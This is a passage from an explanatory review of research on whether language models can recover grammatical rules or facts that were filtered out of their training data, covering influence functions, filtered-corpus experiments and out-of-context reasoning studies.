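where u_S is the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ) over the examples in S, and H_f is the Hessian of f. The term splits into a contribution from each pair of examples. When f curves upwards, as test error does near its minimum, a pair's contribution is positive if the two examples shift the weights in ways that affect the test error similarly.

| Examples removed | True rise in test error | Sum of single influences | Estimate with the extra term |
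|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All five 10s | 25 | 0 | 6.25 |

The extra term helps, but it recovers only a quarter of the effect of removing the whole group. Removing the group moves the model's weight by 5, while the five estimated shifts add up to only 2.5. Each removal leaves fewer examples, so the next one moves the average further, and the method still doesn't account for this. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues tried to correct the estimated shift in the weights, but it gave unstable results when Heo and colleagues tested it.

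Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and small model, ranging from logistic regression to a nine-layer image network. For each combination, they chose 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 per group, and retrained the model without each group. They then measured how well the estimates ranked the groups' effects, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. The simple sum did well on one easy image dataset, but its correlation was close to zero on the harder combinations. The new method did best on all six and improved the correlation by up to 0.67. A high rank correlation only means that the order is right, so the estimated sizes of the effects could still be far off, as in the example above.

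They also used the method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, picking 5 percent of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. Models fine-tuned on the examples with the highest individual influences averaged 57.3, below the 63.0 for randomly chosen examples, probably because the high-influence examples repeated much of the same content. With the extra term, the average was 66.9. This is good evidence that overlap matters in language data too, but the experiment tested how well the method selects useful examples and did not compare its estimates with retraining.

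Filtering a subject out of pretraining is also a much larger change than removing 400 examples. The formula describes what happens close to the finished model, and a model trained without any medical text may end up far from it. Influence functions can suggest which documents to remove together, and researchers have used them to look for the text behind grammatical abilities. But researchers still have to train a model without those documents to find out what removing them does.

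### Too many combinations to try

An experimenter can keep or remove each source, so n sources give 2ⁿ combinations, each of which needs its own trained model. Ten sources give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Calculating an exact Shapley value requires every combination. Brandsæter and Glad reduce the work by grouping the data into a few large subsets and averaging over a random sample of the orders in which the subsets can be added.

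A smaller plan trains two models for each source, one with that source removed and one with only that source kept, plus one model with all the sources and one with none. That takes 2n + 2 models for n sources, or 22 for ten. With three sources, it would distinguish all four rows of the earlier table. With ten, it could show that sources overlap without showing which ones make up for each other's removal, so the experimenter would still have to choose some joint removals.

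Geneticists have the same problem on a larger scale. Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues tested all 128 combinations of seven genes, but the 19,687 genes in their first large collection could form about 194 million pairs. A later version tests only 4,435 pairs, 376 triples and 100 sets of four, all paralogs. Even computer simulations need such shortcuts. *Systematic design of auxotrophic strains and media conditions to probe metabolic functions* uses a model of a bacterium with 1,516 genes, which could form about 580 million triples. The researchers excluded genes that were essential on their own in a standard medium, and counted a triple only if growth stopped when all three genes were removed but not when any one or two of them were.

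Most gene pairs show no interaction, so it matters which pairs are tested. *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016) reports about 550,000 negative interactions among more than 23 million yeast double mutants (roughly 2.4 percent). Harle and colleagues instead tested 472 pairs of human genes that they had reason to suspect would interact. More than half were close paralogs whose counterparts in flies and worms are essential, and most of the others came from statistical patterns in cancer data. Of these pairs, 117 (25 percent) interacted in at least one cell line. The two rates are not directly comparable, because each human pair was tested in 27 cell lines and counted if it interacted in any of them. Only about 5 percent of the pairs interacted in more than half of the lines.

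Selecting pages to remove by similarity also affects what an experiment can find, because it mostly removes restatements of the same facts and may miss the indirect evidence.

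## Can a model learn a grammatical rule with every direct example removed?

Models can often learn a grammatical rule without direct examples, though usually less well than with them. Grammar provides the clearest published cases of models learning from other data what was removed from their training data. A researcher can write a filter that finds nearly every sentence containing some construction, delete those sentences, train a new model on the rest and test it on the missing construction. The subject is harmless, so anyone can read the remaining sentences and judge whether the filter missed any examples.

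Patil, Jumelet and colleagues named this method filtered corpus training in 2024. They removed the direct evidence for one grammatical phenomenon at a time, 15 in all, from an 83-million-word collection of Wikipedia text, and trained models on the rest. They tested the models on minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. The pairs came from BLiMP, a standard collection with 67 types of pair.

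The filters varied greatly in how much they removed. When Dai and colleagues rebuilt them, the filter for sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb, matched 18 percent of the corpus, while the filter for sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" matched fewer than one sentence in 10,000. According to Dai and colleagues, removing all the matches generally had only modest effects on accuracy.

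Patil and colleagues chose to have their filters remove too much rather than too little, so examples the filters missed are a less likely explanation for the results. But three of the filters, including the one for the passive, covered only the words used in the test, so many ordinary examples stayed in the training data. The study also did not identify what the models had learned from instead.

### "A beautiful five days"

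In English, "a" normally introduces something singular, yet people say "a beautiful five days in Texas". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They removed all of these phrases and repeated some of the other text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

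They tested the models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each phrase competed against four broken versions of itself, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". The model had to prefer the correct phrase to all four, which by guessing it would do 0.5⁴ of the time, or 6.25 percent. Models trained on the full corpus averaged about 70 percent, and models that had never seen the construction averaged 47 percent. The share of the margin above chance that survived was therefore

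(47 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25) ≈ 0.64

The direct examples clearly mattered, but nearly two thirds of the measured ability did not depend on them.

Stray examples of the construction that the search missed probably don't explain this result. A few probably remained, since the search rule had caught 17 of 18 phrases in a hand-checked sample. To test how much they could matter, Misra and Mahowald assumed they had missed 300 and added 300 phrases with an ungrammatical word order, such as "ninety whopping a pages", to the training data. The models learned almost nothing about that order from them.

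In another version, the researchers rewrote all the phrases in the ungrammatical order. Models trained on this corpus scored 37 percent on that order, while models trained without any examples of the real order scored 47 percent on it. The real order evidently fits patterns elsewhere in English that the invented one does not.

Misra and Mahowald suspected that the models were learning the rule from phrases such as "a few days", in which "a" also comes before a plural, and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural measurement as singular. They removed these too and measured how much probability the models gave to correct test phrases, adjusting for how common the individual words were. By this measure, removing the sentences that treat measurements as singular made unseen phrases 36.5 percent less likely on average. Removing a larger amount of random text had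 a much smaller effect.

Removing these related constructions usually had little effect if the direct examples stayed in, and had the most effect when the direct examples were removed too. This resembles the negative interaction between two genes that compensate for each other, and it fits the strict definition of compensation.

Some of the indirect evidence was fairly crude. Adjectives are about 15 times as common as numerals after "a" or "an", which already favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". When the team removed text until adjectives and numerals were equally common there, the models assigned much lower probability to the correct phrases. But the models had learned more than short word patterns, since statistical models that use only sequences of two or four words scored zero on the accuracy test.

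Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" mattered very little. They resemble the target more than "a few days" does, because they have the same sequence of adjective, numeral and noun after a different first word. They may have mattered less partly because they were rarer, with about 16,000 examples against 55,000 for phrases like "a few days". Still, someone choosing substitutes by resemblance would have started with them.

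Misra and Mahowald also found that models did better on new phrases when the direct examples in their training data were more varied. They split the 2,448 phrases into one half with many different adjectives, numerals and nouns and another that kept reusing the same ones. Varying only the numerals made little difference. Because variety matters, two filters with the same recall could leave a model with different amounts of an ability, depending on how varied the missed text is.

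A later experiment removed a much more common construction. English speakers choose between "gave Maria the book" and "gave the book to Maria" partly based on the length of each phrase. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained without either kind of sentence still developed preferences based on length, though direct evidence also affected their choices.

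### Searching the whole corpus for indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the related constructions they had thought of. Dai and colleagues instead searched the entire corpus, using influence functions to estimate how much each sentence had contributed.

They trained five reference models of about 67 million parameters, differing only in their random starting weights, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, they ranked every sentence by its estimated influence on a few hundred minimal pairs. They set aside the sentences that matched the phenomenon's filter and treated the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. Then they deleted those 60,000 and trained a new model from the same starting weights on the remaining sentences, in the same order. They tested it on minimal pairs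 not used in the ranking.

For comparison, the team trained models on data with 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency removed. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for every phenomenon and every reference model. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives average accuracy for five of the 15 phenomena.

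| Example of a pair | Full corpus | Random text removed | Indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress crumples", not "The dresses crumples" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| "Carl cures those horses", not "that horses" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "Carlos said that Lori helped him", not "himself" | 77.4% | 77.9% | 61.7% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
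| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "who criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

The largest drops are hard to interpret. Even with the full corpus, the models scored barely above chance on the "herself" pairs, so they knew little of the rule to begin with. A model that doesn't know the rule should score about 50 percent, but the retrained models chose the wrong sentence 94 percent of the time, so the removal had apparently changed which sentence pattern they preferred. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen with phenomena the models had not learned well.

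Five of the 15 phenomena ended below 50 percent. For the other ten, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 17.4 points, with a median of about 9. The drops in these ten are a safer guide to how much the models relied on indirect evidence.

The damage was also quite specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered it by 0.3. Closely related phenomena shared some evidence. One covers agreement in phrases like "those horses", and another covers the same agreement with an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys". Their sets of 60,000 sentences overlapped by 38 percent, and removing either set lowered accuracy on the other phenomenon by about 8 points.

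In the two phenomena where the team tried a smaller removal, deleting the top third of the sentences caused more than half the extra drop that deleting all of them caused. For "those horses", the extra drop was 5.4 points after deleting the top 20,000 sentences and 8.6 points after deleting all 60,000.

### What the sentences had in common

The indirect evidence resembled the test mainly in structure. For 11 phenomena, Dai and colleagues could measure how many of the filter's structural conditions a sentence met without matching the whole filter. The indirect evidence met these conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. On a standard measure, its vocabulary was only 15 to 33 percent more similar to the test's vocabulary than random sentences were.

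One influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The corresponding test uses sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", in which a clause beginning with "who" separates the subject from "themselves". The ESPN sentence passed the filter because it has no such clause, but its reflexive pronoun also has to agree with an earlier noun.

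Matching vocabulary alone was a poor way to find such sentences. The team made another group from the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test's, again leaving out direct evidence. For 13 of the 15 phenomena, accuracy after removing this group was within two points of accuracy after removing sentences at random.

Other influential sentences count as indirect only because the filter is narrow. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" has an ordinary plural noun after "those", but it counts as indirect evidence because "products" is not on the test's list of nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the indirect evidence by hand, so they don't know how many direct examples the filters missed by mistake.

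### Why removing direct evidence did less

Only five phenomena had at least 60,000 direct examples. For these, Dai and colleagues also removed a random 60,000 of the direct examples, and this did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. Most of these removals left a large share of the direct examples in place, so the result doesn't show that direct examples hardly matter. The table orders the five phenomena by the share removed, and both drops are relative to random removal.

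| Phenomenon | Direct evidence removed | Drop without it | Drop without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement across a phrase ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") | 13% | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| Ordinary verb agreement | 21% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Superlatives ("more than 5 forks") | 34% | 1.2 | 32.4 |
| Passives | 57% | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause ("Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer") | 87% | 7.4 | 12.3 |

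The drop from removing direct evidence grows with the share removed, which is consistent with the remaining examples replacing the missing ones. But five different phenomena are too few to establish a trend, and the smallest drops are well within the variation between models.

The comparison is also uneven because the team chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. Individual direct examples can be very influential. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", 90 of the 100 most influential sentences were direct evidence. The share of direct evidence falls to 15 percent in the top 60,000, partly because only about 1 percent of the corpus is direct evidence for that phenomenon.

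More importantly, Dai and colleagues left the direct evidence in the corpus when they removed the indirect evidence. Their experiment therefore shows that models normally learn from indirect evidence, but not how much they would learn from it if the direct evidence were gone. Misra and Mahowald removed both, but for only one construction. Removing the indirect evidence for the rarest phenomena comes closest to removing both, since the corpus has so few direct examples of them. However, the models had usually learned these phenomena poorly.

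### When the remaining text was not enough

*Under the Influence* found much less compensation. It trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the other experiments used, and removed the direct evidence for four phenomena. One was the use of words such as "anymore", which are normal in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". At the largest size, accuracy on 100 pairs testing this phenomenon fell from 86 to 54 percent, which is indistinguishable from guessing. In all, accuracy fell to chance or below on three of the four phenomena.

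The models still largely learned the fourth rule, the contrast between "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", perhaps because the filter had missed some examples. The researchers had chosen rules that they expected to depend on specific examples, often ones tied to a small set of words such as "any" or "himself". Models are more likely to fail to learn these rules than rules that show up in many kinds of sentence. The researchers also trained each model only once, so the exact figures could change with another run.

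Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, avoided filtering altogether. They added invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia and controlled exactly what the model read about each one. To test whether a model knew that an invented person was female, for example, they asked it to choose between "[word] has devoted herself" and "[word] has devoted himself". The training text contained one of three kinds of evidence, in up to 100 copies:

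- The test sentence itself.
- A sentence with the same structure but different words, such as "[word] is painting herself".
- A sentence with a different structure, such as "[word] judges her work".

The models learned from the exact test sentence in all seven phenomena, and from sentences with the same structure in four. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped, and they made the models worse at recognising that an invented verb needed an object. In "every lion hunts what no prey can [verb]", "what" is the object of the invented verb but comes before it. The models seem to have learned only that nothing followed the verb.

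Oba and colleagues tested something different from the filtering studies, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. With a filtered corpus, the model has to extend a rule about familiar words to a construction missing from its training data. In Oba and colleagues' experiment, it has to learn whether a new word is female, plural or needs an object, which is closer to learning a fact. A model could have learned how "herself" works and still fail because it had learned too little about the new word.

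The invented words were also unusually uninformative, because each was a single new symbol with no familiar spelling. When the team replaced the symbols with pronounceable nonsense nouns that had normal plural endings, models scored between 81 and 91 percent on three agreement tests, compared with between 47 and 62 percent with the symbols, even though they had never read any of the nouns. Much of the useful indirect evidence apparently came from the plural "s".

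In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) took up an older debate about how children learn grammar. Some linguists argue that children hear too few examples of certain rules to learn them from speech alone, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. A standard example is turning "The man who is tall can sing" into a question. The correct form, "Can the man who is tall sing?", moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the original sentence.

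Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly spoken language, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. They removed the direct evidence for four grammatical rules from the training data, then compared these models with others trained after such evidence was restored at its natural rate. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, scored as follows when trained on 50 million words.

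| Rule | Direct evidence removed | Direct evidence restored |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on forming "who" and "what" questions | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Which noun "herself" refers to | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 84.9% | 75.2% |

All four scores without direct evidence are above chance, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that models can generalise from indirect evidence. They also found that the models needed more text than children do to learn most of the rules.

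Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference, possibly because the models had already learned the rules from other data. But for yes-or-no questions, they learned very little with or without the direct evidence. The restored examples were also rare, at about 0.2 percent of sentences for these questions and 0.07 percent for "herself". For "wanna", Yang and colleagues list no naturally occurring direct evidence, so the ten-point difference must have come from something else, such as chance or other differences between the corpora.

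A model may also score above chance by using a much simpler pattern than the rule. In the smallest filtered corpus, a model that uses only sequences of up to five words scored 77.4 percent on "wanna", compared with the transformer's 77.7. It beat the transformer on yes-or-no questions, 60.7 percent to 55.7, but fell below chance on "herself". Misra and Mahowald's case is stronger partly because such simple models failed their test completely.

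Indirect evidence can also teach a model to avoid a construction. Someone who often reads "made the rabbit disappear" has some reason to reject "disappeared the rabbit", even if nobody calls it wrong. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most filtering experiments have tested only what helps models generalise, not what stops them. Removing text could in principle strengthen an ability if some of that text had been suppressing it.

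The studies reach different conclusions partly because they manipulate different things.

| Study | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Removed | Left in |
| Misra and Mahowald | Removed | Left in, then partly removed |
| Dai and colleagues | Left in | Most influential sentences removed |
| *Under the Influence* | Removed | Left in |
| Oba and colleagues | Added in some models | Added in others |
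| Yang and colleagues | Removed, then restored | Left in |

### From grammar to hazardous subjects

A model can probably make up for removed examples more easily in grammar than in most subjects, because grammatical rules are general and knowing them helps it predict nearly every sentence. Hazardous subjects probably mix general rules with arbitrary details, as medicine does. A model could learn from text about other drugs that children usually need smaller doses than adults, and apply this to a drug the filter had removed, but it could not learn that drug's correct dose this way.

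A model can also pass a minimal-pair test by giving the grammatical sentence only a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one, even if it would almost never write either. Explaining how to do something complicated, by contrast, requires getting many details right without being shown the options. A small preference that survives filtering is therefore weak evidence that a usable skill has survived.

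The experimental method transfers best to dangerous data, particularly removing the direct and indirect evidence together and planting false examples to see whether text that escaped removal could explain a result. But the method would take a lot of compute at a realistic scale. Dai and colleagues retrained 270 models to check their findings, and although each had only 67 million parameters, training them and the five reference models took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

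They also had a well-developed theory of grammar to help them interpret their results. When an influential sentence doesn't contain the construction being studied, a linguist can often explain what the two share. Dai and colleagues note that for factual knowledge, an influential text that doesn't state the fact may be real indirect evidence or just an error in the estimate, and there is less theory to help tell them apart.

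## Can a model learn a fact that has been removed from its data?

A model can sometimes learn a fact that has been removed from its data, but arbitrary facts, such as the city where a particular physicist died, seem easier to remove than grammatical rules and other general skills. The view that filtering can remove knowledge but not dispositions (how a model tends to behave) depends partly on this difference.

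Experiments with ordinary facts, such as capitals and birthplaces, mostly support the view that removing a fact from the data keeps a model from learning it. But removing only the text that seems to state these facts often leaves much of the model's accuracy on them intact. Removing every mention of the person or place works much better, but it takes out far more text.

### Repeating part of training without the facts

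In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training text and many checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). They could therefore go back to a checkpoint, change the text that came next and repeat that part of training.

They treated each fact as two names and a relation, such as France, Paris and "capital city". They counted the model as right about a fact if it ranked the correct answer above the other candidates. For each stretch of training, they chose facts that the model had got wrong at every earlier checkpoint, got right at the end of the stretch and kept getting right for thousands of steps.

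They then tried to stop the model from learning these facts by replacing documents in the stretch with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length. In one version they replaced every document that contained both names, and in another every document that contained either name. The table shows how much text this changed.

| Model and training steps | Documents with both names | Documents with either name |
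|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, steps 1,500 to 2,000 | 2.9% (6.1% of tokens) | 24.0% (37.3% of tokens) |
| 1 billion parameters, steps 2,500 to 3,000 | 4.7% (8.5%) | 35.0% (50.4%) |
| 7 billion parameters, steps 2,000 to 2,150 | 2.2% (4.7%) | 43.7% (53.4%) |
| 7 billion parameters, steps 3,000 to 3,150 | 0.5% (1.0%) | 17.3% (28.2%) |

Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer for that type of question would achieve. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the models from learning the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the models had not just become worse overall.

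Not all of the surviving accuracy should be attributed to compensation. The models had already trained for at least 1,500 steps on unaltered text, which probably stated many of the facts, and gains from repeated mentions can accumulate. But the earlier text was not enough by itself, because the models failed to learn the facts when all mentions were removed from the next stretch. Documents with only one of the two names had apparently helped. Some may have stated the fact in other words, for example by calling Paris "the French capital".

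In the reverse experiment, the team moved documents with both names into an earlier stretch of training. The models then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. So documents with both names help a model learn a fact, but don't guarantee that it will.

Many exam questions can't be reduced to a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each of these questions and replaced them. With a keyword search, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8 to 48.3 percent on a set of science questions, but only from 89.8 to 76.0 percent on MMLU. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored about 25 percent on either test. Preliminary tests with 2,000 documents per question gave similar results.

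These searches were imprecise. The team asked GPT-5 whether each document in a sample of the matches, including those matched by pairs of names, contained enough information to answer the question. Between 10 and 61 percent did, depending on the test and the method. Some of the remaining accuracy could therefore come from relevant documents that the searches ranked too low.

Chance also affects which questions a model answers correctly. The team chose exam questions that the original model had answered correctly, but repeating the training on the same text in the same order reproduced only 78 to 90 percent of those answers. They attribute this to small differences in how the computation was spread across processors. An experimenter who trained only one filtered model could mistake this variation for an effect of the filter.

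### Removing facts from one language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, avoided the problem of earlier text by using a second language. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and computer code and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. Because they controlled all the Persian text, they could remove 500 facts from it and test whether the model could still recall them in Persian.

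Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20 percent. In the easier of the test's two versions, the wrong options were picked at random from the answers to other questions of the same type. In the harder version, they were similar to the right answer, so a question about an Iranian poet's birthplace would offer only Iranian cities.

| Persian training text | Persian text removed | Accuracy, close options | Accuracy, random options |
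|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| All sentences with the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |

With close options, the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points, from 26.0 to 46.6 percent. When the team removed only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, about two thirds of that gain survived:

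(40.0 − 26.0) / (46.6 − 26.0) ≈ 0.68

When they removed every sentence that named the subject, less than a third survived:

(32.4 − 26.0) / (46.6 − 26.0) ≈ 0.31

As a control, the random removal took out nearly as much text as removing every sentence about the subjects, but kept all the sentences that named a subject or an answer. Accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that targeted removal lowered accuracy because of what the removed sentences contained, not because the model trained on less text.

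Most of what survived the narrower removal seems to have come from the remaining Persian text. Oji and colleagues looked at facts that the model got wrong in English, since it could hardly have carried those over from English to Persian. It still got 30.1 percent of them right in Persian after the narrower removal, compared with 32.1 percent with the complete text. After the broader removal the figure was 24.4 percent, about the same as for the model that had never trained on Persian. The researchers suspect that the model had linked names across sentences. For example, one sentence of a biography might name its subject and the next might read "she was born in Shiraz."

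They also tried replacing the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that contained the name but no clues to the answer. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0 percent. But when they phrased the test items as questions instead of statements, the models trained on neutral sentences did slightly better than those trained without the name, so it is unclear whether familiarity with a name helps or hurts.

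Removing every mention of well-known subjects means losing a lot of text. The 437 subjects in this study accounted for 8.5 percent of the Persian text, even though the team had already left out the most common ones. Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have accounted for about 6 percent of all tokens. A developer could remove every mention of an obscure person without losing much text, but doing the same for a large country would remove too much.

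### Where the surviving answers come from

Some of the answers a model still gets right after a fact is removed are good guesses. People with Persian names are often born in Iranian cities, so a model can guess a person's birthplace from their name without having learned it. Oji and colleagues removed the subjects of some Persian-related facts from a model's Persian training text, then tested the model in Persian on the facts it knew in English. It got 55.2 percent right when the wrong options were random, but 25.0 percent when they were close to the right answer and such patterns helped much less. The model without Persian training scored 44.2 percent on such facts with random options.

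An educated guess can count as a weak form of compensation for the removed fact, but it fails for exceptions. Parliaments usually meet in the capital, but not always, and a model that guesses an Iranian was born in Iran will be wrong about one born in Vienna. A test of mostly typical cases will therefore overstate how much the model knows.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, estimated how often models answer correctly about facts that seem to be missing from their training data. They trained eight models on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that contained both names in each fact. They then fitted a curve to the results. If x is the number of matching sentences,

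chance of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α measures how quickly a model learns from additional mentions. If there are no matching sentences, x is 0 and the chance is 1 − 0.88, or 12 percent, whatever the value of α. The questions had about 32 options on average, and a random guess among 32 options would be right about 3 percent of the time.

The 12 percent comes from a curve fitted to all the facts, so it is only a rough estimate for the unmentioned ones. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their matching may have been too crude, or that the models learned from related facts or made educated guesses. They did not measure how much each contributed.

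A filter's designer should worry most that a model will learn a removed fact from related facts. Suppose one page says that a composer and her brother were born in the same village, and a page about the brother names the village. Neither page states where the composer was born, but together they imply it. Nadkarni and colleagues list chains of facts like this among the possible reasons for the accuracy that remained in their experiment, but they did not test whether the models had used any.

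A model can also learn a fact from text in another language, which counts as direct evidence rather than compensation. After Oji and colleagues removed all the Persian sentences about a subject, the model was right in Persian on 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English and 24.4 percent of those it didn't. For a model without Persian training, the figures were 27.5 and 24.1 percent. If the wider gap arose only because some facts are easier than others, both models should have shown it. So the model transferred some knowledge from English to Persian, but not much.

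How much knowledge carried over from English to Persian depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model scored close to a model without Persian training. On subjects with between 1 million and 10 million mentions, it correctly recalled in Persian 51 percent of the facts it knew in English, compared with 82 percent when the Persian text was complete. The typical Persian-related subject had only 284 English mentions, compared with about 196,000 for the typical internationally known subject. These results come from one small model and two languages with different scripts. More knowledge might carry over between languages that share an alphabet and many words.

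Finally, the filter may have missed passages that state the fact. A search for a name misses passages that refer to the same thing in another way. An article about a player for the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call the team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". It may also use "Buffalo" to mean the city, so adding "Buffalo" to the search brings in irrelevant text.

*LMEnt* labelled about 400 million mentions of people, places and other things in English Wikipedia. Links and name-recognition software found at most 318 million of them. The other 82 million or more came only from a step that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. The paper also found that models learn facts better from text that names its subject explicitly, so these missed mentions probably teach less than their number suggests.

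The same problem arises with whole passages. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed every training sequence that shared a run of words of a chosen length with certain passages, then trained a new model. The new model could still complete some of the passages word for word. Some of these had shorter matching fragments left in the training text, and others were predictable enough for the model to continue anyway.

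### Working out a fact from scattered clues

Out-of-context reasoning is when a model draws a conclusion from text it saw in training that is not in its prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, a model identified an unnamed city as Paris. The team had given Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place.

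All the known places were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained small random errors, so no single example revealed the answer. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle around the known place. A distance from a second place usually narrows the location to two points, and a third distance shows which is right. The models had to do something equivalent with distances spread over thousands of separate examples.

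When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use the city's identity to answer a question about its food. When asked which food was common in the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as wrong options, they gave the correct food an average probability of 57 percent. The fine-tuning data contained no questions of either kind.

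The fine-tuned models probably connected each label with its city during training, rather than by recalling the clues when asked. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the team put up to 200 of the examples into its prompt and did not let it reason step by step.

Other tasks showed the limits of this ability. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 could usually write out a simple one, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. In a harder version, each group of examples came from one of two functions, with no label showing which. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when asked which two functions had produced them. A model can therefore learn to use a pattern without being able to describe it, so testing only whether it can describe the pattern could miss what it has learned.

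GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both. Size may not be the only reason, since OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently. In 2024, the team concluded that models were unlikely to learn removed facts this way where safety was at stake, because the reasoning required would be much more complex. That conclusion is less reassuring now, because today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

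A stronger reason for caution is that GPT-3.5's pretraining data had already covered the location, language and food of Paris, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to that information. If a filter had removed everything about Paris from pretraining, the distances would still have identified a spot in northern France, but the model would have had no name or cuisine to connect with it.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can recognise an example of something it has only seen described. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on any of the chatbots' replies. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

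The team then filled the prompt with replies typical of one chatbot, presented them as the model's own and asked the model its name. After German replies, GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84 percent of the time, but this is less impressive because it gave that name 49 percent of the time without seeing any replies. It could not reliably name the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini showed no evidence of the ability.

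The descriptions also made later training more effective. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o further, in seven rounds, on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions reached 50 percent such words after four rounds, while a model without that training took all seven. If this happens more generally, text that only describes an ability could reduce the training needed to add that ability later. But the team could run this experiment with only one of the three chatbots, and the descriptions had no such effect on GPT-4o mini.

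Both studies fine-tuned finished models on small datasets that contained little except the relevant clues. In pretraining, the same clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents, which should make them harder to combine. But pretraining text is also more varied, and *Connecting the Dots* suggests that this could help. Neither study shows that a model will work out a missing fact during pretraining.

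### Few documents for a fact, many for a skill

Facts may also be easier to remove because fewer documents teach them. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to estimate which pretraining documents most affected the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Answers to factual questions depended on relatively few documents, while reasoning drew on a broader set, especially documents that show how to carry out a procedure. For example, a worked solution to one arithmetic problem can help a model solve another with different numbers.

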